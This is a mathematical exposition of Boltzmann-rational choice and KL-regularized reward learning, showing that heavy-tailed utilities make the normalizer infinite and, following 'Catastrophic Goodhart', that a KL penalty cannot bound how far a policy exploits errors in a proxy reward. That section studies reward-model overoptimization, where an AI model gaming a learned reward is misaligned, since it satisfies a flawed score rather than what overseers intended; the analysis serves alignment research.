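# Boltzmann-rational choice models and heavy-tailed utilities

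## The Boltzmann model of noisy choice and its uses in reward learning

The Boltzmann-rational model describes a chooser who tends to pick better options but does not always pick the best one. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of how good the option is, and a single number sets how strongly quality affects the choice. Physicists use the same formula for the states of a gas. Economists know it as the multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers as the softmax. The model is the usual starting point in reward learning, the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do or say they prefer.

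Probabilities must add up to one, so the formula divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, and that sum must be finite. If there are infinitely many options and a small share of them are enormously better than the rest, the sum can be infinite, in which case the formula doesn't define any probabilities.

### The model and a small example

An option x is whatever the chooser can pick: one action, a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions), a piece of text. Its utility U(x) is the number that says how good it is for the chooser. The base distribution μ describes how often the chooser would pick each option with no regard to utility. In these terms the model is

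p(x) = μ(x) exp(β U(x)) / Z(β)

Here β is the inverse temperature, or rationality parameter, and Z(β) is the normalizer, the mean of exp(βU) under μ. This mean is the sum Σ μ(x) exp(βU(x)) for a finite list of options and an integral for a continuum. At β = 0 the chooser samples from μ. As β grows, the choice distribution concentrates on the best option, if there is one.

In this example, three options have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and μ gives each a probability of 1/3. The last column of the table below gives the KL divergence of p from μ, which is the average of log(p(x)/μ(x)) under p, using natural logarithms. It measures how far the chooser's distribution p has moved from the base distribution μ.

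| β | Z(β) | P(utility 0) | P(utility 1) | P(utility 2) | Mean utility | KL(p‖μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.70 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1.575 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 7,392 | 0.00005 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 1.993 | 1.058 |

An option's probability is its share of the normalizer Z. At β = 5 the best option contributes more than 99% of Z, and this dominance by the highest utilities causes problems when utility has no upper bound.

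The base distribution μ matters as much as the utilities. If μ is not uniform but assigns 0.90 to the worst option, 0.09 to the middle one and 0.01 to the best, then at β = 1 the best option is chosen only 6% of the time and the worst 74%.

Dividing one probability by another removes Z:

p(x)/p(y) = [μ(x)/μ(y)] · exp(β[U(x) − U(y)])

Adding a constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that only the product of β and the utility scale can be inferred from choices. Saying that someone "has β = 3" is therefore meaningless unless the units of utility are specified.

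### Why an exponential

One justification for the model is that it is the least committal description of an imperfect chooser. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for something good enough. Suppose we know only that the chooser's expected utility falls short of the best available utility by an amount ε. Many distributions satisfy this constraint. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy relative to a base measure. If the base measure is a probability distribution μ, this is the one with the smallest KL divergence from μ. The result is the Boltzmann model, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β, with larger errors giving smaller β. In the three-option example, the shortfall is 0.425 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. The derivation assumes that a best option exists, because it measures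 error as the shortfall from that option's utility.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put a price on deliberation instead. They picture a chooser who draws candidates at random until one lands in a target set. They then ask what cost of search varies continuously with the probability of a hit, rises as the target shrinks, and adds up when the chooser narrows the search in stages. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of that probability will do. From this they arrive at a chooser who maximizes

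E_p[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖μ)

that is, expected utility minus an information cost. Write τ for 1/β and p_β for the Boltzmann distribution. When Z is finite, substituting the definition of p_β turns the objective into

τ log Z(β) − τ KL(p‖p_β)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p_β is the unique best choice, and its value is τ log Z. In the example, this value is close to the plain average, 1, when β is near zero. It rises to 1.31 at β = 1 and 1.78 at β = 5, and approaches the maximum, 2, as β grows.

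In a procedure from the same theory, a chooser draws an option from μ, accepts it with probability exp(β[U(x) − c]), and otherwise draws again. Accepted options follow the Boltzmann model exactly if c is at least as large as the highest utility. With c = 2, our chooser looks at 2.0 options on average when β = 1 and 3.0 when β = 5. A large enough c always exists for the finite option sets that Ortega and colleagues work with, but not when utility has no upper bound.

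Economists more often put the noise inside the chooser's evaluation. The chooser adds an independent random error to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. The resulting choice probabilities are exactly the softmax if μ is uniform and each error is τ times a standard Gumbel variable, whose probability of falling below z is exp(−e^(−z)). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves this by fixing the error on one option, multiplying the probabilities that each other option has a lower total, and integrating over the fixed error. The integral equals that option's softmax probability. (A non-uniform μ can be handled by first adding τ log μ(x) to each utility.) The standard deviation of the error is about 1.28τ, so a low β (a large τ) describes a chooser who misjudges options badly.

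The choice rule depends on the assumption that the errors are Gumbel-distributed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that Gaussian errors give a different rule, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. For a continuum of options, *A\* Sampling* (2014) replaces the list of separate errors with a "Gumbel process", in which the highest perturbed value over a region is a Gumbel variable centred on the logarithm of that region's total weight. Over the whole option set, that centre is log Z, up to units, so this construction also requires Z to be finite.

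Pitis derives the Boltzmann model from axioms. His Policy IIA (independence of irrelevant alternatives) requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to depend only on the difference in their utilities, through a function ψ that is the same for every pair. Policy monotonicity requires a better option to get a strictly higher probability. For any three options a, b and c, the probability ratio of a to b times that of b to c must equal that of a to c. So ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the utility difference between a and b, and d₂ is the difference between b and c. The only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, a step Pitis credits to Luce's 1959 work.

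Pitis adds two axioms about the value of having a choice. Value IIA requires an option's probability to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it, and value monotonicity requires that improving an option never lower the menu's value. Together with the policy axioms, these imply that the menu's value is expected utility plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier characterization that constrains how the odds between options change with temperature, so an analyst who controls the noise can test the model against data.

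Pitis's theorem requires at least three options, because with two, any increasing function of the utility difference satisfies Policy IIA. It also covers only finite option sets. Pitis thinks the ratio argument would extend to a continuum, with μ as an extra modelling input. But that argument only constrains the odds between options, which remain well defined even when Z is infinite, so it does not guarantee a valid probability distribution.

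There is also a well-known objection to IIA itself. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. With a uniform μ, the paraphrases together get 91% of the probability and the distinct response gets 9%. Setting μ to 1/2 for the distinct response and 1/20 for each paraphrase would fix this case, but it requires knowing in advance which responses are duplicates.

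### Where reward learning uses the model

In learning from demonstrations, also called inverse reinforcement learning, a person shows the desired behaviour and an algorithm looks for the utilities that would explain it. Jeon and colleagues treat the demonstration x as a choice from every trajectory the person could have produced:

P(x | U) = μ(x) exp(β U(x)) / Σ μ(x′) exp(β U(x′))

They leave out μ, which is equivalent to assuming it is uniform. The sum runs over all trajectories x′, nearly all of them unobserved. The sum cannot be dropped, because each candidate utility function has its own normalizer. Suppose the person in our example picks the third option at β = 1. That choice has probability 0.665 if the utilities are 0, 1, 2, and 0.787 if they are 0, 0, 2. The chosen option has utility 2 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the utility of the second option, which the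 person rejected. In practice, researchers approximate the sum, and Jeon and colleagues list quadratic approximations, Laplace approximations and importance sampling among the methods in use.

A variant applies the softmax at each step to the actions available in the current state, replacing U with the long-run value of taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. Skalse and Abate (2025) mean this stepwise form when they call the Boltzmann-rational model the most prominent behavioural model in standard inverse reinforcement learning, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. With finitely many actions, its normalizer is a finite sum. The model describes a chooser who fails to optimize, but with a fixed β it does not describe one who is experimenting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) therefore pairs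 it with the assumption that the learner's estimates of the reward approach the truth over time.

Pairwise comparisons ask less of the model. A person sees two options and says which is better. With equal base weights on the two, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(x) − U(y)]))

With a utility gap of 1, the choice agrees with the true ranking 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. The normalizer has two terms, so it is finite whenever both utilities are. Pitis's axioms do not single out the exponential when there are only two options, so Bradley–Terry is justified more by convenience and its derivation from Gumbel noise than by any theorem about consistency.

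Most users of the model hold β fixed across all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead varies β with the probability D that a cognitive bias shaped a given answer. A language model estimates D, and β is a logistic function of θ − D, where θ is a tuned threshold, so answers more likely to be biased count for less. In the training data, biased answers beat correct ones three to one by default, but models trained with this adjustment still chose the unbiased response more often than models trained without it.

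Comparisons of this kind supply the learned score, or proxy reward, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is where the model turns up again in a different role. Here nobody is describing a person. A developer wants the language model to score well without drifting far from a reference model, and so looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[U] − τ KL(π‖μ)

where μ is now the reference model, U is the proxy reward and τ is the penalty weight. This is the objective of Ortega and colleagues again, and for each prompt it has the same solution:

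π(y) = μ(y) exp(U(y)/τ) / Z(1/τ)

A penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to an inverse temperature of 10, so one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes the optimum in terms from physics, with reward as negative energy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives the most careful statement, taking the maximum only over distributions with finite expected absolute reward and finite KL divergence. It also traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

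The letter β has opposite meanings in these literatures, so a reader who applies a value from one paper to another can easily invert it by mistake.

| Source | Its symbol | Symbol here |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues; Pitis; Horter and colleagues | β | β |
| Ortega and colleagues | α; Q for the prior policy | β; μ |
| *Exponential families from a single KL identity* | β; a for the base | τ = 1/β; μ |
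| *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*; *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* | β; π_ref | τ = 1/β; μ |
| Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues | kt; energy E | τ; −U |

### Heavy tails, across options and within one

The utilities of options drawn from μ are heavy-tailed if the share of options with utility above x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every λ > 0, the share multiplied by exp(λx) has no upper bound as x increases. Equivalently, Z(β) is infinite for every positive β.

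The standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, or power law, in which the share of options above x is x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. A lognormal utility, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, is also heavy-tailed, but its tail is lighter. The table compares both with an exponential distribution scaled to match the Pareto at x = 10.

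| Share of options with utility above | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Lognormal, median 1, log standard deviation 1 | 1.1 in 100 | 2 in a million | 2.5 in a trillion |
| Exponential | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^200 |

If U is lognormal, all its moments are finite, but exp(βU) has an infinite mean for every positive β. A finite variance for U therefore does not guarantee a finite mean for exp(βU). Some authors reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude the lognormal.

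Boltzmann choice is also used in work on multi-armed bandits, where a chooser repeatedly picks one of K "arms", each of which gives a random reward, and tries to find the arm with the highest average. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that the usual softmax strategy is suboptimal under any monotone learning-rate schedule, and proposes a variant whose guarantees also hold for heavy-tailed rewards. *Boltzmann Exploration for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) assumes only that each arm's rewards have a finite p-th moment for some p above 1 and at most 2. Its strategy has closed-form choice probabilities, and the regret, which is the reward lost by not always playing the best arm, grows like T^(1/p) over T rounds.

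In that setting, repeated observations of a single option are heavy-tailed. Three arms with average rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have the same normalizer Z as the three options in the earlier example, however much individual payments vary, but the averages are difficult to estimate. When utilities are heavy-tailed across options, Z can be infinite even if every utility is fixed and known exactly, because better options become rare too slowly as utility increases.

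Errors in a learned reward usually belong with the spread across options, though they can look like observation noise. If a trained reward model always gives the same text the same score, its error on that text is also the same each time, so averaging repeated scores does not remove it. The optimal policy under KL-penalized training weights each text exponentially in its score, including the error.

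## Checking whether the choice probabilities can be normalized

The Boltzmann model exists at a given β exactly when Z(β), the mean of exp(βU) under μ, is finite. Z(β) depends only on the distribution of utility under μ, so two menus with the same distribution have the same Z(β), even if one contains texts and the other investments.

Statisticians call the mean of exp(βU), taken as a function of β, the moment generating function of U. Harremoës, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2016), in *Thinning and Information Projections*, note that this is another name for the partition function, which is the physicists' term for Z. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the same fact for language models. It lets them replace a sum over every possible response with an average over the rewards of responses drawn from the reference model. (They write β for the penalty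 weight τ, so they evaluate the function at 1/τ.)

To see when the function is finite, let S(x) be the share of options under μ with utility above x. If no utility is negative, integration by parts gives

Z(β) = 1 + β ∫₀^∞ exp(βx) S(x) dx

The factor exp(βx) grows with x while S(x) shrinks, so Z is finite only if S(x) shrinks fast enough to offset the growth. Lowering β slows the growth, so if Z is finite at one positive β, it is finite at every smaller one. Each distribution of utility therefore has a critical β, possibly zero or infinite, and the choice probabilities can be normalized below it but not above it.

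### Three regimes

If utility has an upper bound u_max, then exp(βU) never exceeds exp(βu_max), so the choice probabilities can be normalized for every β. The same is true of a Gaussian utility, even though it has no upper bound, because a Gaussian tail falls like the exponential of −x², which eventually shrinks faster than exp(βx) grows for any β.

An exponential tail is the borderline case. If the density of utility is r·exp(−rx), multiplying it by exp(βx) gives r·exp(−(r − β)x). This has a finite integral only if β is below r, and then the chosen utilities are again exponential, with the lower rate r − β and a mean of 1/(r − β). For r = 1, the chooser's average utility is 2 at β = 0.5, 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. At β = 1 the integral is infinite, so the choice probabilities can't be normalized. Because β must stay below r, it can't be read in the usual way, as a scale from random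 choice to perfect maximization.

With a Pareto or lognormal utility, the choice probabilities cannot be normalized for any positive β. For a Pareto tail with α = 2 and β = 0.1, the product exp(βx)S(x) is 0.018 at x = 20, 2.2 at x = 100 and about 12,000 at x = 200. It falls until x = 20 and then grows without bound, so checking only utilities below 20 would miss the divergence. A smaller β moves the turning point outward (to x = 200 for β = 0.01) but does not remove it. The lognormal tail falls faster than any power of x, but log S(x) falls only like the square of log x, so βx eventually outweighs it and the product still diverges.

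| Utility under μ | β for which the model exists | Z(β) | Utilities of the chosen options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded above by u_max | all | at most exp(βu_max) | bounded above by u_max |
| Gaussian, mean m, standard deviation σ | all | exp(βm + β²σ²/2) | Gaussian, mean m + βσ² |
| Exponential, rate r | below r | r/(r − β) | exponential, mean 1/(r − β) |
| Pareto, any α | none above 0 | infinite | undefined |
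| Lognormal | none above 0 | infinite | undefined |

Whether the choice probabilities can be normalized depends on the distribution of utility, which can be much heavier-tailed than the distribution of the options. Suppose each option is a number x drawn from a standard normal distribution. If U = x, Z(β) is finite for every β. If U = x², Z(β) is finite only for β below 1/2, where it equals (1 − 2β)^(−1/2). If U = x³ or U = exp(x), Z(β) is infinite for every positive β.

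Even a small heavy-tailed component makes Z infinite. If one option in a billion has a utility drawn from a Pareto distribution and the rest have utility zero, Z is at least a billionth of the Pareto normalizer, so it is still infinite. When the utility of a trajectory is the sum of independent rewards at each step, Z is the product of the normalizers for the steps, so one heavy-tailed step rules out every positive β for the whole trajectory.

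At the critical β, whether Z is finite depends on finer details of the tail. Take utilities of at least 1 whose density is proportional to exp(−x)/x^k. At β = 1 the exponentials cancel and leave 1/x^k. For k = 1, Z is infinite. For k = 2, Z is finite but the chosen options have infinite mean utility. For k = 3 both are finite, and the mean utility is 2. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives the extra condition that separates the last two cases. The Boltzmann distribution attains the maximum τ log Z if Z is finite and |U|exp(βU) also has a finite mean. For k = 2 that mean is infinite, so the chooser's expected utility and information cost are both infinite and their difference is undefined. The condition on the mean holds for any positive β below the critical value.

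### Why a heavy lower tail does no harm

When β is positive, exp(βU) is at most 1 for any option with zero or negative utility. These options therefore add at most their total mass under μ to the normalizer, however heavy the lower tail of U is.

Suppose every option is a loss of at least 1, and the share of options that lose more than x is 1/x. The average loss under μ is infinite. But at β = 1 the normalizer is 0.148, and the Boltzmann chooser loses 1.48 on average. Even a small positive β gives enormous losses almost no probability.

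The check therefore requires only the upper tail of the utility to be light. A utility equal to minus a nonnegative cost always passes. If β were negative, describing a chooser who seeks out bad options, only the lower tail would have to be light.

### A KL penalty does not keep heavy tails in check

*Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) gives the largest value of the objective of Ortega and colleagues as τ log Z for any utility bounded below, without requiring Z to be finite. When Z is infinite, the objective therefore has no upper limit, and its KL term does not stop a chooser from pursuing ever rarer options.

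Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a construction that shows how this happens. Pick a threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. Scale up the probabilities of all options with utility above t, by a common factor, until they total c/t. Scale down the rest to total 1 − c/t. The ratio of the new distribution to μ takes only two values, so the KL divergence has two terms:

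KL = (c/t) log[(c/t)/S(t)] + (1 − c/t) log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − S(t))]

For a Pareto tail with α = 2, S(t) is 1/t² and the options above t have a mean utility of 2t. Giving them probability c/t adds about 2c to the chooser's mean utility, whatever t is. With c = 10, the mean rises from 2 to about 22. At t = 10,000, the first term of the KL divergence is 0.001 × log(100,000), or 0.0115, and the second is −0.0010, so the divergence is 0.0105 nats (units of natural logarithm). At t = 1,000,000, the mean rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats and the new chooser differs from μ in about one choice in 100,000.

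For every heavy tail, the penalty can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a suitable threshold t. The penalty is at most (c/t) log(1/S(t)) plus a term that goes to zero as t grows. If the tail is heavy, then for any a > 0 there are arbitrarily large thresholds at which S(t) exceeds exp(−at). At those thresholds log(1/S(t)) is below at, so the penalty is below ca plus the vanishing term. For an exponential tail with rate r, log(1/S(t)) equals rt, so the penalty approaches cr.

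The next table shows the construction for three distributions. For each, the probability above t is adjusted so that mean utility rises by exactly 20. The lognormal has median 1 and log standard deviation 1. The exponential has mean 2, like the Pareto.

| Threshold t | KL cost, Pareto α = 2 | KL cost, lognormal | KL cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 9.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0105 | 0.068 | 9.99 |
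| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.0016 | 10.00 |

For an exponential utility, the Boltzmann distribution with a mean of 22 has a KL divergence of 7.60 nats from the base distribution, the smallest of any distribution with that mean. Moving probability above a threshold to reach the same mean requires a larger divergence. For a lognormal utility, the required divergence has no positive lower bound, because it approaches zero as the threshold rises, though more slowly than for a Pareto utility.

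Kwa and colleagues give the general result in their Theorem 1. For any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, and any positive M and ε, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε. Their definition of a heavy tail is slightly stricter than the one used here, because it requires exp(λx)S(x) to go to infinity rather than just be unbounded. The argument works under either definition if the thresholds are chosen suitably.

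Expected utility can even grow without limit along a single sequence of choosers while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. In one example, Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of utility above t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. For the Pareto distribution with α = 2, this adds about 2t^0.2 to the mean. At t = 10 billion, the mean rises by about 200, and the KL divergence is less than a millionth of a nat.

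Light tails behave differently, as their Theorem 2 shows. If Q is light-tailed and KL(P‖Q) is bounded, the mean of P is bounded too, and it approaches the mean of Q as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers. A shorter route to the upper bound starts from a decomposition in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, which implies that, whenever Z(β) is finite for some positive β,

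E_p[U] ≤ [KL(p‖μ) + log Z(β)] / β

Every β that passes the existence check therefore gives an upper bound on how much utility a chooser can gain at a given KL divergence. For a Gaussian utility, the tightest bound is σ√(2KL), which is about 0.14 standard deviations when the KL divergence is 0.0105 nats. Under the Pareto, the same divergence allows a gain of 20 units, or any other amount. The inequality limits only gains, so if the lower tail is heavy, a chooser can still lose a great deal at a small KL divergence, though a maximizer has no reason to. The remaining theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concern trained policies and errors in a learned reward.

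### What is left of the maximum-entropy argument

When utility is heavy-tailed, the derivation by Jeon and colleagues fails because, for any target above the mean utility under μ, no distribution with that expected utility is closest to μ. The construction above gives distributions that meet the target and have a KL divergence from μ as close to zero as one likes. None of them can have a divergence of exactly zero, because only μ itself does, and its mean utility is below the target.

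Taking the limit of the approximating distributions doesn't help. They converge to μ as their divergence from it goes to zero, so the limit describes a chooser who ignores utility. The extra expected utility comes from ever larger gains with ever smaller probability, and it disappears in the limit.

Fixing τ or a KL budget causes similar problems. With a fixed τ, the objective has no maximum, so the optimal policy is undefined. With a fixed budget, expected utility can be arbitrarily large however small the budget, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes. An analyst also can't recover β from the size of the chooser's error, because that error is undefined when there is no best option.

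This kind of failure is known outside reward learning. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) warns that on infinite spaces the exponential-family distribution with the required averages may not exist. Harremoës and colleagues prove this for a case that starts with a Poisson distribution. The Poisson has a light tail, but the square of a Poisson count is a heavy-tailed utility in the terms used here. They look for the distribution of counts closest to the Poisson that has the same mean but a larger variance. No such closest distribution exists, and the divergence can again be made arbitrarily close to 0. A solution would have to multiply the Poisson probability of each count n by an exponential whose exponent includes a positive multiple of n², and this exponential grows faster than the Poisson probabilities shrink.

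In the same setting, they show that a closest distribution exists again if the analyst fixes the third moment as well as the mean and the larger variance, provided some distribution with those moments has finite divergence from the Poisson. The analogue for a choice model is to fix the mean of U² along with the mean of U, which suggests weights of the form exp(β₁U − γU²) with γ positive. These weights can always be normalized, but they peak at U = β₁/(2γ). Among options above that point, a better one gets less weight relative to μ than a worse one, which is a strange way to model someone who is trying to choose well.

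Light tails do not guarantee a solution either. For countable option sets, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* proves that a Boltzmann distribution with the target mean exists when Z is finite for every real β and the target lies strictly inside the range of available utilities. With exponential tails, some targets in that range may be unattainable. In the earlier example with density proportional to exp(−x)/x³, the critical β is 1 and the mean utility there is 2, so no Boltzmann distribution has a mean above 2, although the utilities have no upper bound.

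### Real choice sets are finite

One objection is that real choice sets are finite. A person compares a handful of products, and a language model with a limited context window can produce only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues concede in a footnote that a distribution over a finite set is bounded and so cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. They call such a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution approximates it well over its range.

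Z is finite for any finite set of options, as the objection says, but if utilities follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters, the choice probabilities depend heavily on how many options the analyst includes. Suppose N options have utilities drawn from the Pareto distribution with α = 2, μ gives each option probability 1/N, and β = 0.1. The best option's utility has a median of about √(N/log 2). The table sets each option's utility to the median for its rank. Its last column repeats the calculation for exponentially distributed utilities with the same mean of 2, for which β = 0.1 is well below the critical value of 0.5.

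| Number of options | Best utility, Pareto | Z, Pareto | Best option's share of choices, Pareto | Best option's share of choices, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1.2 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 1.3 | 3.5% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 | 120 | 18 | 91% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,201 | about 10^46 | practically 100% | 0.001% |

With 100 options, the two models look nearly alike, and the chooser seems to favor the best option only slightly. With a million options and the same β, the chooser under the Pareto is a perfect maximizer. The change is abrupt, with the best option's share passing one half at about 5,500 options. Reducing β to 0.01 only raises that threshold to about 1.4 million.

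Probability theory explains why the columns diverge. Each option contributes exp(βU) to the normalizer before division by N, and the best option's share is the largest contribution divided by the total. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018) cites a 1980 result of O'Brien that this share goes to zero, as the number of independent draws grows, if and only if the contributions have a finite mean. That mean is Z(β) for the full distribution, so whether Z(β) is finite also determines whether the best option's share goes to zero as the menu grows.

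At the other extreme, *Subsequential Version of Breiman's Conjecture* (2026) recalls a result that goes back to Darling. For unbounded contributions, the ratio of the largest contribution to the sum goes to 1 in probability exactly when their tail is slowly varying, which means that multiplying a large threshold by a constant has almost no proportional effect on the share above it. If U is Pareto, the share of options with exp(βU) above w is ((log w)/β)^(−α). Doubling w adds only a constant to log w, so the condition holds for every α and every positive β. It also holds if U is lognormal. So on a long enough menu, the best option takes nearly all the choices, no matter how small β is.

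Exponentially distributed utilities with β above r are an intermediate case. The contributions then follow a power law with index r/β, which is below 1, and the best option's share varies from menu to menu without settling at 0 or 1. At β = 2r, the sum of all contributions is on average twice the largest one.

A cap on utility creates the same dependence. If we keep the Pareto distribution with α = 2 and β = 0.1 but exclude all options with utility above some cap, the mean utility under μ stays close to 2. But the Boltzmann chooser's mean utility is 3.6 with a cap of 50, 31 with a cap of 100, 188 with a cap of 200 and 990 with a cap of 1,000. For high caps, the model describes someone who almost always picks an option just below the cap, so its prediction mostly reflects where the analyst put the cap.

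KL divergence is also a weaker measure of how selective a chooser is when menus are long but finite. Zhang and colleagues consider n utilities drawn independently from a Weibull distribution, for which S(x) = exp(−x^θ) with θ between 0 and 1. Their chooser picks the best option with probability c/log n and otherwise picks at random. They measure selectivity by mutual information, the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities for a particular menu and those averaged over all menus. Mutual information stays bounded as n grows, while the expected utility of the choice increases at least in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ − 1). For θ = 1/2 and c = 1, mutual information always stays below 1 nat, but the chosen option's average utility is about 10 on menus of a thousand options, 17 on menus of a million and 31 on menus of a trillion, compared with 2 for a purely random pick.

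Language models have far more options than the choosers in these examples. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences in their experiments at more than 10^2000. The normalizer over such a set is finite, but nobody can compute it by enumeration, and a sample may miss the responses that contribute most to it. Anyone who relies on a finite option set to make the model valid should therefore state the number of options or the cap, and check whether the fitted probabilities stay about the same when it changes tenfold.

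## Measuring how heavy the tail is

Whether Z(β) is finite depends on the upper tail of utility under μ, which an analyst usually knows only from a sample. The analyst usually draws options from μ, scores them, plots the scores against distributions with known tails, and estimates a tail index. The last step is to search for high-utility options that random draws would miss. Each step catches some mistakes, but none can prove that Z(β) is finite or infinite.

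### Drawing and plotting the sample

The analyst has to fix the base distribution μ first, because the same score can have a different tail under a different μ. In KL-penalized training, μ is the distribution of the reference model's responses to one prompt, sampled from its unmodified probabilities. Common generation settings change this distribution. For example, top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, which may remove the rare responses that matter most.

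Each prompt also has its own Z, so pooling scores across prompts is risky. If rewards are normal for every prompt but have different standard deviations, the pooled scores contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would and can look heavy-tailed.

A quantile plot (Q–Q plot) compares the sorted scores with the values expected at the same ranks under a reference distribution. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points fall on a straight line. An exponential reference is more informative here than the usual normal one because the exponential is the borderline case for Z. Points that curve upward on a normal plot show only that the tail is heavier than normal, which is also true of an exponential tail.

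The exponential plot shows utility against the exponential quantile q, where a share exp(−q) of options has higher utility. An exponential utility with rate r equals q/r, so the plot is a straight line. A Pareto utility equals exp(q/α), so the plot curves upward ever more steeply. A normal utility grows only like √(2q), so the plot flattens as q increases.

Swapping the axes gives a log-survival plot, which shows log S(x) against x. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) recommend plotting the scores of incorrect responses this way to find the tail of a reward model's errors. If we plot utility instead, the steepness of the curve at large x gives the critical β. The steepness is r for an exponential, keeps increasing for a normal, and falls toward zero for a Pareto or lognormal.

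The last few points on any of these plots are very noisy. In a sample of 30,000 from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the largest value lies between 9.2 and 13.3 nine times out of ten, so a single outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail.

### The Hill estimator

For a Pareto tail, the logarithm of U/t among options with utility above t has mean 1/α, whatever t is. The Hill estimator is the sample version of this mean. Sort the utilities from largest to smallest, U₁ ≥ U₂ ≥ …, choose how many of the top values to use, k, and compute

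1/α̂ = (1/k) Σ log(U_i / U_{k+1}), summing over i = 1, …, k

The standard error of α̂ is about α̂/√k if the tail really is Pareto.

Suppose the five largest utilities in a sample are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and k = 4. Dividing the first four by the fifth gives 2.5, 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25. The logarithms of these ratios average 0.526, so α̂ is 1/0.526, or about 1.9, with a standard error of nearly 1.

Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the Boltzmann probabilities, but the same calculation then gives an α̂ of 5.3. The estimate depends on where zero utility is set, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. The effect is small only when the top utilities are much larger than the shift.

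Analysts therefore plot α̂ for many values of k and look for a range where it is stable. The next table gives typical estimates from 30,000 draws, leaving out sampling noise.

| Utility under μ | α̂ at k = 1,000 | α̂ at k = 100 | α̂ at k = 10 | β for which Z is finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | none above 0 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | none above 0 |
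| Exponential, rate r | 4.2 | 6.6 | 8.9 | below r |

The Hill plot stabilizes for power laws, but the lognormal estimates keep drifting even though Z is infinite. Kwa and colleagues' claim that the plot should stabilize if the distribution is heavy-tailed is therefore too broad. A plot that never stabilizes is evidence against a power law, but it isn't evidence that Z is finite.

A related method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ equals 1/α for a power law and is negative for many bounded distributions. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change ξ. But ξ is zero for the normal, the exponential and the lognormal, so even if we knew that ξ was exactly zero, we couldn't tell from that whether Z is finite.

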